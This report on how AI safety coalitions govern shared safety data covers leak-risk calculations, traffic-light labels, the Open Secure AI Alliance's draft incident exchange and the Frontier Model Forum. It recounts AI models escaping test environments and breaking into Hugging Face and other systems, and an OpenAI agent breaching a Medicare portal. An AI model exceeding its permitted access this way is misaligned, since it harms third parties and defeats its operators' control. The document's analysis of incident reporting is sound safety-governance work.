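# Governance of AI safety coalitions: charters, rules for shared data and independent oversight

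## Why companies withhold safety information, and the documents meant to change that

An AI safety coalition is a voluntary group of organisations, some of them competitors, that work together on safety under common rules. Much of what it can do depends on information that only its members have, such as what went wrong with a model, how someone bypassed its safeguards, or what it could do in a test. Frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, hold most of this information. Airlines, nuclear operators and chemical manufacturers have faced similar problems, and some of their answers are decades old.

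Demand for information sharing in AI is recent and fairly strong. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports how more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society ranked the work that would do most for AI security. They placed sharing information about threats and incidents second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. The paper argues that when one company discovers a failure or attack, the others often don't learn of it until it happens to them. Reports also need to be quick, because models change so fast that a vulnerability found today may not matter in a few months.

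These are all reasons for others to want to read a company's safety report. The company that would write it already knows what it contains, and could be harmed if the information spreads. A coalition's governing documents are meant to make sharing worth that risk, so it helps to start with what the company would share.

### Four kinds of information

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) offers a way to rank sensitive material by how much trust is needed to share it. The paper is about what the British and American AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models, should share with similar institutes abroad. But much of what those institutes know comes from companies, which have much the same worries about sharing as governments do.

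The framework sorts information by whether it contains sensitive proprietary material and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or damage national security. If neither applies, the information is a "no brainer", which an institute should share by default. Examples are testing standards and definitions of an AI incident. If either clearly applies, the information is "high trust", and an institute should keep it out of the wider network and perhaps share it with one close ally. This group includes reports of cyber incidents at AI companies, test results from before a model's release, access to unreleased models, and proprietary details such as model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). Unclear cases fall into a "gray area" and are decided separately. They include detailed test methods and test results that an institute shares after a model's release.

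Applied to companies, this gives a rough order, by how much trust sharing requires, for the four kinds of information a coalition might ask for. Incidents and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) need the least trust, if someone first removes the technical detail. Thurnherr puts full cyber incident reports in the top group because they expose a company's vulnerabilities, but allows that less detailed versions might circulate. Weaknesses in safeguards need more trust. A prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions is useful to defenders and attackers in the same form, and deleting the author's name does not make it safer. Test results from before release need still more, since they show rivals what a company is about to release. Details of the model itself need the most, and few safety purposes require them.

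The order of the middle two is debatable, but it seems clearer that companies can easily agree on the definition of an incident and find it hard to hand over a full report of one. A coalition could quickly agree on vocabulary and mistake that for progress on sharing.

### Reasons for silence

The most obvious reason companies withhold safety information is that it could leak to rivals. Thurnherr points out that every added recipient makes a leak more likely, and that leaked test results could steer competitors or attackers towards research they would not otherwise have tried. Companies may stop volunteering information if they see it mishandled.

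Companies also withhold safety information because they fear lawsuits. If a weakness hurts somebody in June, a written report showing that the company knew about it in March could be used against the company in court. Regulators could use the same report. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit through which six large AI developers cooperate on safety, addresses this fear in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). If joining a sharing group exposes members to a legal duty to report, the Forum expects them to limit what they share, and considers that a rational response. It proposes keeping formal reports to governments separate from voluntary sharing, and handling most near misses through voluntary sharing.

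Competition law also discourages sharing, though less directly. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the mere possibility of an antitrust case can deter cooperation on safety, even where the fear has little basis in law. In 2024, Anthropic asked the US government for guidance on which kinds of safety coordination the law allows. Companies may want such guidance in writing because their lawyers have little to gain by approving an exchange with competitors.

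A company that searches hard for its own failures will find more of them than one that does not. If outsiders judge companies by how many failures they report, the more careful company will look less safe and its reputation will suffer.

Free-riding would remain a problem even if companies' fears about reporting went away. Reporting takes staff time, and the benefit goes to those who read the reports. A member that reads everything and files nothing does better than one that does both, and if enough members notice this and stop filing, there will soon be no new reports.

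### The sums for one report

A small example shows how these reasons combine. All the numbers are illustrative; nobody has measured them.

Suppose that each member holding a report has a 0.5% chance of leaking it, independently of the others, and that a leak would cost the reporter $10 million. Write *p* for the chance that one member leaks, *n* for the number of members and *L* for the loss. The chance that nobody leaks is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so the reporter's expected loss from leaks is

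[1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*] × *L*.

Suppose also that the report is worth $0.2 million to each of the other members and nothing to its author. The two group sizes below are roughly those of the Frontier Model Forum and the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations.

| | 6 members | 120 members |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a leak | about 3% | about 45% |
| Expected cost to the reporter | $0.3 million | $4.5 million |
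| Value to all the other members | $1.0 million | $23.8 million |
| Value to the reporter | nothing | nothing |

In both groups, the author loses by filing the report, but the other members gain far more than the author loses, so the group as a whole would want it filed. Moving from 120 members to six makes the author's loss fifteen times smaller, which may be small enough for the author to file out of goodwill, but it is still a loss. Moving to six members also sacrifices nearly all of the report's value, because 114 organisations that could have used it never see it.

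A report shared with 120 members would be as safe as one shared with six only if each member's chance of leaking it were one-twentieth as high, at 0.025% instead of 0.5%. A large group's actual risk is probably higher than this estimate, because its members' security will vary and the least careful will account for most of the total risk.

Let *r* be the benefit the reporter gets back, zero so far, and *c* the cost of reporting even if nobody leaks, such as staff time and legal exposure. A purely self-interested company reports when *r* is larger than *c* plus the expected loss from leaks. Each governing document affects one or more of these terms.

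### What each document has to settle

The charter sets out the coalition's purpose, membership, voting, funding and how its rules can be changed. Membership sets *n*. If a simple majority can admit newcomers, a company filing today cannot know who will be reading the archive next year. The amendment rule matters too, because a promise of confidentiality gives little protection if the majority can loosen it later, unless the looser rule applies only to reports filed after the change. Gekker and colleagues would also have a sharing body set its access tiers and fees, and exclude commercial matters in writing. Voting is difficult in a mixed group because one vote each lets organisations that never file decide how to treat the reports of those that do, while votes in proportion to fees give control of the rules to the largest companies, which outsiders would most like to see checked.

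A charter on its own binds nobody who has not agreed to it. That is the job of the participation agreement, the contract each member signs. It should state what a member must report and how soon, and its confidentiality duties should outlast membership. It can also raise *r*, by making access depend on contribution. Suppose all 120 members in the example file one report each. Every member then receives 119 reports worth $0.2 million apiece, or $23.8 million, against an expected cost of $4.5 million for its own. Reporting now pays. But any single member would do better still by collecting the $23.8 million and filing nothing, so the clause works only if the coalition really does cut off members that never contribute. (It also has to judge whether a report has any substance, or members will pay their dues in trivia.)

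The same contract can contain a safe harbour, a promise that nobody will use a good-faith report against its author. This lowers *c* and *L*, but only within limits, because members can promise not to sue one another but cannot bind a regulator or an injured customer who never signed the contract.

Data-handling rules cover who may see a report, what they may do with it, how long they may keep it and what happens if it leaks. Cybersecurity groups commonly control who may see a report with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that senders attach to information. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains the standard. Version 2.0 has been FIRST's authoritative text since August 2022, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) adopted it that November, according to CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Definitions and Usage*.

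| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | The individual recipients and nobody else |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients of the organisation who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

The *Data Handling Policy* of RH-ISAC, an information-sharing group for retail and hospitality companies, builds on these labels. It requires recipients to get explicit permission from the source before sharing information more widely than its label allows.

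A coalition that adopts these labels also needs its own rules for applying them. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* defines "organisation" broadly enough to include all the members of an information-sharing body. On that reading, a company in a coalition of 120 that received an amber report could share it with the other 119 and with their clients. The stricter amber label would exclude the clients but not the other 119 companies. The coalition's rules should therefore define "organisation" as a single company. They should also state which version of the protocol applies, because the definitions have changed. In CISA's (2023) side-by-side comparison, the older red label refers to the participants in a particular exchange or meeting, while the newer one refers to individual recipients.

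In the example, the labels reduce *n* for one report without shrinking the coalition. If only 12 of the 120 members run the affected kind of system and only they receive the report, the chance of a leak falls from 45% to about 6%, and the expected cost falls to $0.6 million. De-identification, which means removing details that show who filed a report or whom it concerns, reduces *L* instead. If a leak would cost the reporter $2 million when the report is anonymous, compared with $10 million when it is named, the expected cost of sharing it with all 120 members falls to $0.9 million.

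A traffic-light label specifies who may see shared information but not what they may use it for. The Frontier Model Forum's list of permitted uses is a usable model for rules on use. It includes improving safeguards, preparing for incidents and testing models, and most entries are expressly limited to safety and security. Retention, leaks and the system that stores the reports each need their own clauses. Gekker and colleagues would treat that system as a high-value target, which it plainly is, because it would hold a record of every member's weaknesses.

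The competition-law policy reduces *c*. It lists the subjects that members may not discuss, such as prices, customers and plans to hold back products, and specifies who sets the agenda, who keeps the minutes and when a lawyer must attend. It may also route reports through a trusted intermediary, a neutral body that receives them, removes identifying details and passes on the lessons. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, thinks some third party of this kind is necessary because companies that exchange such information directly risk breaking antitrust law. Felstead puts more weight on direct dealings between developers, which make binding commitments and hands-on technical work possible, and would change the law or the official guidance to allow them. Whatever the law requires, an intermediary has another advantage in the example, because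 only one organisation reads the raw report.

Intellectual property terms determine who owns a report and what licence its readers get. If a member circulates a thousand prompts that defeat its safeguards, the report is of little use to other members unless they can train on the prompts, but allowing that gives competitors a training set. A licence for safety purposes only is the natural compromise, but it is hard to police because, as Thurnherr observes, research that makes a system safer also tends to make it more reliable, and therefore a better product. Clear terms lower *L* by limiting what a rival may lawfully do with the material, and they protect the report's value to everyone else.

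Conflict-of-interest rules deal with people who could profit from what they read or decide. They affect the term *p*, if deliberate misuse counts as a kind of leak. The disclosure at the front of *AI Security Priorities* is a good example of how to handle such a conflict. The paper recommends more security testing and auditing, and three of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells both to AI developers. Two of the three hold equity in it. The disclosure states all this, acknowledges that Irregular could gain financially, and adds that Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. RAND, the research institute that ran the review, then gave the full disclosure to reviewers with no financial stake and asked them whether the method could have favoured the conflicted parties and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. That is much better than only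 stating that the authors have interests. But the conflicted authors still wrote the paper, and a coalition would want to go further by barring members from voting on cases about themselves or close rivals.

A breach and expulsion procedure can also lower *p* by penalizing carelessness. If the prospect of a penalty halved each member's chance of leaking, the expected cost in the group of 120 would fall from $4.5 million to about $2.6 million. The procedure has to name an investigator and a decision-maker, and set out an appeal process and a range of penalties. A coalition whose only penalty is expulsion will hesitate to use it against a member that supplies a fifth of the reports, so suspending that member's access for three months is a more believable threat. It also makes sense to treat a member that admits a leak within a day more gently than one that hides it, because the member whose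 report leaked can still limit the damage if it hears in time.

The rules do little good if nobody can tell whether members follow them, so the last document is the terms of reference for outside reviewers. It states what they may inspect, who appoints and pays them, who can dismiss them and whether they may publish. Oversight is independent here if the members under review cannot appoint the reviewers on their own, dismiss them or stop them from reporting. Reviewers lower *p* by making breaches easier to find. They also add to the number of people who see the shared data, so the data-handling rules must bind them too.

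### Five questions for a published commitment

A coalition can publish documents under all of these titles without making anything in them enforceable. Ball treats governing as setting rules, enforcing them, resolving disputes about them, and holding to account those who disobey. These four tasks, with one addition, give five questions for testing any commitment.

1. What does a member owe, and by when?
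2. Who can see whether the member did it?
3. Who decides whether there was a breach?
4. What follows from a breach?
5. Who can change the rule?

The fifth question is the added one, and it matters because a member that can rewrite a rule while under investigation doesn't have to show that it complied. A commitment is an enforceable mechanism if it has good answers to all five questions, and a published principle, meaning a public statement of what members intend, if it has an answer only to the first.

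Companies led by Microsoft and Ericsson launched the Trusted Tech Alliance at the Munich Security Conference on 13 February 2026 to reassure governments and customers who were uneasy about depending on foreign technology. The launch statement, Trusted Tech Alliance (2026), lists 15 signatories from ten countries, including Anthropic, Google Cloud and Amazon's cloud business. Three days later, Microsoft (2026) counted 16 because it included the chip-equipment maker ASML. The signatories agreed to five principles, which the statement describes as clear and verifiable. The second is "Operational Transparency, Secure Development, and Independent Assessment".

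The launch statement does not specify what an independent assessor would examine, or when or how often. It also names no assessor. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that members will attest to their own compliance and that the principles also include provisions for independent assessments (Mukherjee, 2026, *Microsoft, Ericsson lead global tech alliance for digital trust*). This partly answers the question of who can see the information, but it makes each company the first check on itself. The statement leaves the last three questions unanswered, with no decision-maker, penalty or procedure for amendment.

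At launch, this was only a published principle, although the alliance's members do promise to use "contractually binding security and quality assurances" with their suppliers.

The alliance issued a launch statement, not a charter, and did not set out to make its members exchange incident reports. A public claim can have some force even without a way to enforce it, because customers can ask for the assessment before they sign a contract, and consumer-protection authorities in many countries can act against false claims. But both checks depend on outsiders. An enforceable version could be short, though fewer companies might sign it. Each member might commission an assessment by 31 March every year from a firm on a list kept by a panel of non-members. The firm would send its findings to both the member and the panel, and the panel could suspend a company's right to use the alliance's name.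 Any change to the rule would need the panel's consent and six months' notice.

### Whether rules or trust come first

The usual reason given for drafting these documents is that companies will not share safety information until they know the terms. The Frontier Model Forum argues for designing the structure well at the start, before trust erodes or members leave, and warns that a major accident would force hurried decisions on whatever arrangements existed by then. Gekker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion on different grounds. They think everyone already knows that sharing would help, but that the field lacks the institutions and technical systems to do it.

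The opposing view is that people share information with people they know, and write things down afterwards. Thurnherr allows for something similar, suggesting that trust built in practical forums can lay the ground for more advanced collaboration. Maggie Amato, a former security leader at Salesforce and a founding member of a consortium that caps its first cohort at 50 people, is blunter. She wants to hear what actually broke at other companies, not to receive another framework document, and says such candour happens only "in a small room with people who trust each other". Her remark comes from Trust3 AI's *AI Trust and Security Consortium (AITSC) Launches to Set Peer-Defined Standards* (2026), a company press release for a group that had yet to meet, so it is evidence of what practitioners want more than of what works. The consortium also has a strict confidentiality agreement, so it does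 not rely on trust alone.

The Forum's history can support either side. Its members signed an agreement in March 2025 and built legal and technical systems to carry it out, which seems to put rules first. But they then tried it among only six companies, several of which had already worked together in the Forum for more than a year. The Forum reports that the first year of sharing led to concrete safety improvements. Outsiders have had little information to check that claim against. In late 2025, Felstead found very few public details of how the members shared anything.

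The sums above suggest that the two views fit groups of different sizes. Among six companies whose staff know one another, *n* is small and *p* is probably low, so a short contract may be enough to begin with. In a group of 120 organisations, most will never have dealt with most of the others, so they have to rely almost entirely on written rules. The risk comes when the small group expands into the large one, because each new member with access to the archive could leak any report already in it, including those filed when the members all knew one another.

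## The Open Secure AI Alliance and its proposed incident exchange

Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a large coalition, on 27 July 2026 with hardly any written rules and without a published charter or a board. Eight days later, some of its members proposed that companies report their AI systems' break-ins and near misses to a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The proposal specifies what to report and how soon, but it offers little to companies worried about the consequences of reporting.

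### From a break-in to a coalition

Earlier that July, models that OpenAI was testing escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the models hacked several organisations, including Hugging Face, and that Anthropic's models had also escaped from tests and hacked other companies.

Little of the response to the incident was compulsory. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes the investigations as voluntary and limited. They produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered. Californian officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation.

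Accounts of why Nvidia founded the alliance differ. Tech.eu presents it as an attempt to avoid a repeat of the Hugging Face break-in. The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation* connects it to the release of Kimi-K3, a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, that came close to the best closed models. Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, later told a conference in Prague that the company wanted "to get ahead of the conversation" in Washington about new AI laws. All three motives may have played a part, but only the first has much to do with reporting incidents. The launch statement, NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety*, promised open tools and work on finding and fixing software vulnerabilities.

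The draft of SAFE, which covers incident reporting, came out as a request for comments on 4 August. The Linux Foundation's announcement, *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), credits the draft to contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members. By then the alliance had more than 120 organisations, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*.

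On 2 September, the alliance Nvidia had created moved to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects and had been one of the alliance's first partners. THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026) reports that the move was meant to give competing vendors a neutral place to work together. Membership has kept growing. GitLab's *Building AI security in the open* (2026) announced that the software company had joined in October, and Weatherford said "hundreds and hundreds" of companies were waiting for the Linux Foundation to vet them.

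### A charter that is hard to find

A charter reportedly took effect on 1 September. The alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, describes the alliance's aims and sends applicants to the Linux Foundation's enrolment system, but it does not give the charter's terms, including any on board seats, fees, confidentiality or amendments. The Linux Foundation normally attaches a project's charter to the contract that members sign, so companies that have joined since the move have presumably seen it. Others can only infer its terms from the Foundation's usual model.

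Two other Linux Foundation projects illustrate that model. *The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) Participation Agreement* includes the charter of a group that works on the security of open-source software. The *OSERA Directed Fund Participation Agreement* includes the charter of a fund that pays for patching software used by financial companies. OSERA's charter took effect on 8 July 2026, less than three weeks before Nvidia launched the alliance.

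| | OpenSSF, 2024 | OSERA, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Premier members' seats on the board | One each | One each |
| General members' seats | One for every ten members, up to three | One for every five members, up to three |
| Other voting seats | Three: the technical council's chair, an associate member and a representative of security contributors | None |
| Ordinary decisions | Simple majority, with half the board present | Simple majority, with half the board present |
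| Board meetings | Private unless the board decides otherwise | Private unless the board decides otherwise |
| Changes to the charter | By the board, with the Linux Foundation's approval | By two-thirds of the whole board, with the Linux Foundation's approval |

A premier seat in OSERA costs $100,000 a year. General members pay between $15,000 and $90,000 depending on how many people they employ, and approved non-profits and government bodies pay nothing. Companies must also belong to the Linux Foundation, which charges its own fees.

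These rules give a lot of power to the companies that pay most. Suppose ten of 120 companies bought premier seats under OSERA's rules and the other 110 were general members. The 110 would share three representatives, so the board would have 13 votes, and nine would be enough to amend the charter. The ten premier members could therefore amend it without any votes from the general members' representatives, if the Linux Foundation agreed. With seven representatives at a meeting, four could adopt an ordinary policy, again with the Foundation's approval. Members promise in advance to comply with such policies once they have notice of them.

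If the rules on shared data were an ordinary policy, four people could loosen them with the Linux Foundation's approval. Requiring that approval is a safeguard, because the Foundation doesn't compete with the members. But a company deciding whether to hand over an incident report would have good reason to want the confidentiality terms in the charter.

OSERA's contract and charter have no clause on members' confidential information. This is not a serious flaw in a fund for patches and standard formats, but an exchange for incident reports could not work without such a clause. It would need a separate agreement or a heavily altered version of the standard one.

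The model also provides little independence. In OSERA, members hold every seat. Contributors to OpenSSF's technical projects, who need not belong to a member company, elect one representative, but that representative would hold only one of 16 votes on a board with ten premier members. The SAFE draft calls for independent governance in which no vendor or part of the industry controls the findings. A board like this would struggle to provide that independence if companies that might have incidents to report held most of the votes.

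### The Coalition for Secure AI

Two years earlier, another industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI, had published its charter at the start. It launched in July 2024 as a project of OASIS Open, a standards organisation, and under that organisation's rules. The coalition's *CoSAI Charter* (2024) covers its purpose, scope, first deliverables and licences. The scope includes risks such as model theft and the poisoning of training data, but excludes misinformation, bias and other questions of content. In the charter, the coalition promises papers on three subjects by the end of 2024. It releases documents and data under one public licence and software under another.

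A company could know what it was joining with that coalition, but not with Nvidia's launch. However, the charter does not require members to share anything sensitive. Members decide whether to contribute existing work, and the charter gives Google's security framework as an example of work that Google may choose whether to contribute. The public licences suit guidance and software that anyone may use, but they would not work for a confidential account of a break-in. The coalition chose relatively easy work, where trust matters little, and its charter fits that work well.

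The biggest AI companies have been willing to join a security coalition with their rivals. The Coalition for Secure AI names an Anthropic employee as co-chair of its technical steering committee, alongside one from IBM. An unofficial profile, *CoSAI*, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta among the coalition's premier sponsors, together with Nvidia and Microsoft. The AI companies may be more comfortable in a coalition that asks for no confidential reports, or they may object to something else about Nvidia's alliance.

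### What SAFE members would report

According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, SAFE members would have to report when an AI system accesses or exploits someone else's system without permission, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live system after its operator has begun to suspect that it has no permission to be there. Members would also report certain near misses.

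The draft would require companies to report incidents regardless of intent. If a company's model attacked a real network because it mistook it for a simulation, the company would still have to report the attack, though the mistake might help explain what happened. The rule is sensible given the proposal's origins, since "we thought it was contained" is the natural excuse after a test goes wrong.

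The rule about continued probing is harder on the company. To report such an event, it must state in writing that its staff suspected a problem and that the activity continued, which would be very useful to someone suing it.

Near misses are easier to hide than break-ins. A break-in has a victim, who may notice it and complain, so a member that hides one runs some risk. But if an agent tries a stolen password on another company's server and the password fails, quite possibly nobody except the agent's operator will ever know. SAFE would depend almost entirely on the operator's good faith to report near misses, and a vague definition of the term would make it easy for the operator to decide that nothing reportable had occurred.

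Members would also preserve evidence, which THE Journal lists as prompts, logs, the record of an agent's steps and its requests to other software, the versions of the model and its safeguards, credentials, human approvals and a full timeline. Justin Boitano, who runs Nvidia's enterprise computing business, told Axios that SAFE is modeled on NASA's aviation reporting system. For this evidence, he compared the harness, the software around a model that lets it use tools and act, to an aircraft's flight recorder.

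The records could settle questions that a written summary would leave open. For example, a company might report that its agent ignored an instruction to stay within a list of permitted targets, when the log shows that nobody gave it the list. The records would also be dangerous to keep, because they could contain working credentials and a step-by-step account of a successful attack, which others could use to repeat it. The duty to preserve evidence therefore needs to come with a duty to secure it and eventually delete it.

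SAFE's reviewers would examine safeguards, tools, monitoring, human decisions and suppliers as well as the model. They would also ask whether a cloud or testing partner had undermined a control the company relied on. If an agent had reached a real system by mistake, they might recommend blocking all outgoing connections except approved ones, having someone independent check the isolation of the test environment, or stopping the agent automatically whenever its permitted scope was unclear. SAFE could publish its lessons as reusable tests, detection rules and model configurations.

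Publishing the lessons would improve safety even at companies that never join, but it would also give companies less reason to join. A developer outside SAFE could read the recommendations and fix its own test environment without reporting any incidents. SAFE therefore can't use access to the guidance as a reward for reporting, but it could offer contributors something extra, such as early warnings or more detailed findings.

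The draft invites government agencies as "non-controlling observers". It also separates learning from enforcement. The Linux Foundation describes SAFE as a place for shared learning, with less attention to blame, and says it would respect existing legal and regulatory duties. Having government observers is compatible with this separation only if the rules limit what they can see. An agency that sits in on the analysis of a raw report may later have to decide whether to investigate the company that filed it, and the company's lawyers will consider that before it files. Observers could attend discussions of de-identified cases instead.

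### The Medicare breach on SAFE's timetable

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Minor effects would not have exempted the incident from SAFE, because the duty to report depends on unauthorised access rather than the amount of harm.

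SAFE's rules could not have applied to the breach, because it happened before the draft was published and OpenAI is not a member of the alliance, but they can still serve as a test. Depending on the exact days, the government waited between nine weeks and a little over 17. The table shows what the rules would have required of a member if the breach had happened on the first or last day of June and every deadline ran from that day.

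| Duty in the draft | Breach on 1 June | Breach on 30 June |
|---|---|---|
| Notify affected organisations | As soon as possible | As soon as possible |
| Notify customers of a credible data exposure, within 72 hours | 4 June | 3 July |
| Send SAFE a first confidential report, within four business days | 5 June | 7 July |
| Publish a preliminary factual report where appropriate, within 30 days | 1 July | 30 July |
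| Give an update on repairs, within 90 days | 30 August | 28 September |

(The 7 July date allows for the US Independence Day holiday.)

On either date, a member that met the deadlines would have told Australia long before September. When the government actually learned of the breach, SAFE would already have had a confidential report for at least eight weeks, and the company would have been finishing its repairs or reporting on them.

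The draft's general rule, to notify affected organisations as soon as possible, is the duty that matters most here and the least precise. Cybersecurity Dive describes the 72-hour limit as a deadline for telling customers, whereas Australia's government owned a system that someone else's agent had entered. Under the general rule, a company could argue for weeks about what was possible while it investigated. A fixed limit for telling the victim, even a generous seven days, would have been easier to enforce.

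The confidential report to SAFE might have helped. SAFE's stated job includes informing affected parties promptly, so its staff could have contacted Canberra if the company had not. The public report is a weaker guarantee because it is due only "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", and a company whose lawyers are worried can usually cite one of these.

A better reporting deadline might run from when a reasonably careful operator would have noticed the breach, with the preserved logs as evidence. A deadline that runs from discovery would probably be workable, since a company can't report a breach it hasn't noticed, but it would reward companies for not looking. If OpenAI had discovered the breach only at the end of August, for example, telling Australia in September would look much less like a delay. Under the stricter rule, somebody would need the authority to read the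 logs and decide when the company should have noticed.

All of this applies to a hypothetical member. OpenAI would have had no obligations to SAFE on any of these dates, however well SAFE had worked.

### Nvidia's answers to its critics

Axios points out that SAFE has no formal safe harbour for companies that disclose damaging details. The alliance is counting on the cybersecurity industry's existing habit of sharing intelligence about threats. Julien Soriano, a senior security executive at Nvidia, said there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share.

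That experience may not carry over. A company that shares threat intelligence is usually describing attacks or attempted attacks on itself, so it looks like a victim. A SAFE report will often describe what the company's own system did to somebody else, which may read as an admission of fault. The lack of pushback among people who have already joined is also weak evidence about the companies that haven't.

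The calculations in the previous section suggest that legal exposure deserves more attention than leaks. Sharing a report with all 120 members gave an expected loss of $4.5 million. If only SAFE's own staff read the raw report, and SAFE is as careful as one ordinary member, the expected loss falls to $50,000. If analysts from ten companies read it as well, the expected loss is about $500,000. SAFE's basic design, in which a central body collects reports and passes on lessons, could therefore address most of the fear of leaks, but it wouldn't reduce the risk from lawsuits or regulators. The 30-day public report adds to that risk, because the facts a company has to publish stay confidential for a month at most.

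A safe harbour in the members' contract could cover a case where one member's agent broke into another's network. Protecting members from legal action by outsiders, such as the Australian government, would require legislation.

The draft also states no penalty for a member that fails to report. SAFE could promise that no report will lead to a penalty and still suspend a member that kept a break-in secret for three months. Supporters of the draft can argue that SAFE exists for learning and that people hide their mistakes when they expect punishment, but this is a reason to avoid punishing companies for the incidents they report, not to ignore companies that conceal them. Of the five questions for a published commitment, the draft answers the first well by specifying what a member must do and when. It also partly answers the question of who could check, through victims and preserved logs. But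 with no consequence for a breach, it remains closer to a published principle than to an enforceable mechanism.

The most visible criticism of the alliance is that several major AI developers are absent. The day after the launch, Muncaster (2026) published *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*. Tech.eu found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were missing from the alliance's list of members. Its members do include model developers such as Microsoft and Mistral, but the incidents that led to SAFE came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

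According to The Stack, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he stayed out because he was worried about the weaponisation of open-weight models, and he called for mandatory safety testing of all models. OpenAI's absence is harder to explain this way because, as Tech.eu notes, both OpenAI and Google had signed the open letter in favour of open-source AI from which the alliance grew. When asked in Prague why OpenAI was not a member, Weatherford said that a number of big companies had not signed up and that many others were still waiting for approval, but he did not say whether OpenAI had applied.

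The missing companies matter because they hold evidence that the exchange needs. Hugging Face could tell SAFE what it found on its own servers after the July break-in, but OpenAI, which is outside the exchange, held the prompts, the agent's record of its steps and the design of the failed test environment.

This is less of a problem once a model is in general use. A software company that builds an agent on OpenAI's or Anthropic's model often runs the harness itself, so it has the logs. If enough of these companies joined SAFE, it could learn a good deal about how those models fail at customers' sites, but it would learn much less about accidents inside the developers' laboratories, where the Hugging Face break-in began.

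One way around the problem would be to let companies join SAFE without joining the alliance. The draft covers both proprietary and open models, and its list of possible members includes model developers in general. A company that disagrees with Nvidia about open weights might still report incidents to a body that took no position on the issue. The alliance makes this harder by describing open models and weights on its home page as "foundational" to secure AI.

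Critics also doubt that companies will tell their rivals anything useful while racing for the AI market. Asked in Prague whether the alliance was only symbolic, Weatherford said that its success would depend on its participants, and pointed to how many there were. He conceded that some companies would always ask whether sharing was in their interest. That concession is more persuasive than the number of members, which is weak evidence of how many reports they would file. SAFE is still a draft, so joining the alliance has not committed anyone to file a SAFE report.

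A long membership list could even discourage reporting if members read one another's raw reports. With 500 members in the earlier example, the chance of at least one leak would rise from 45% to about 92%. Weatherford said that the alliance has a vetting process because it may not want some companies and countries as members. If its charter resembles OSERA's, though, the board can reject applicants only on reasonable grounds that it applies equally to everyone. It could require good security, but could not exclude a company just for being a rival.

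### Where SAFE stood in December 2026

By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the alliance had adopted SAFE or that SAFE had received any reports. In September, the alliance's website still presented it as a request for comments. Four months is not long to settle rules that 120 organisations have to agree on, and we cannot yet infer from the absence of reports whether companies would file them. So far, the evidence about SAFE concerns only its design.

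The alliance has been quicker to produce tools. On 1 December, Nvidia released Model Risk Bench, a set of tests and methods for finding and reducing risks in AI models that it developed with Microsoft and other alliance members. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that the set includes a shared list of risk definitions. These tools may well be useful, and developing them did not require any company to disclose a break-in.

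The same article mentions Nvidia's expected purchase of Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Hugging Face was a victim of the incident that led to SAFE and helped draft the proposal, so the sale would bring two of the five drafters named by the Linux Foundation under one owner. OSERA's rules would limit the merged group to one board representative, and OpenSSF's would limit it to two votes. Neither rule would stop Nvidia from influencing how SAFE investigates an attack on Nvidia's own subsidiary. To prevent that, SAFE would need a rule that keeps a company's staff and owners out of cases involving that company.

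## The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement

The Frontier Model Forum's members exchange sensitive safety information under a signed contract, while SAFE is still a draft. The members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, the four big developers missing from Nvidia's alliance. The Forum has described in some detail what the contract covers, but has disclosed little about its terms and almost nothing measurable about its results.

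### Members, board and money

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, members' fees fund the organization, which does not lobby. It is a non-profit under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, the category for business associations. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, answers to a board of members' representatives.

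The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six board members, one from each company. Four work in policy or global affairs. The Forum's operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. If the six companies paid equal fees, each would have paid about $500,000 in 2025, five times the price of a premier seat in OSERA.

In their launch statement, *Our purpose*, the Frontier Model Forum's founders promised a charter and an advisory board with members from diverse backgrounds. The Forum's current description of its governance mentions only the executive director and the members' board, so it identifies nobody who could provide independent oversight.

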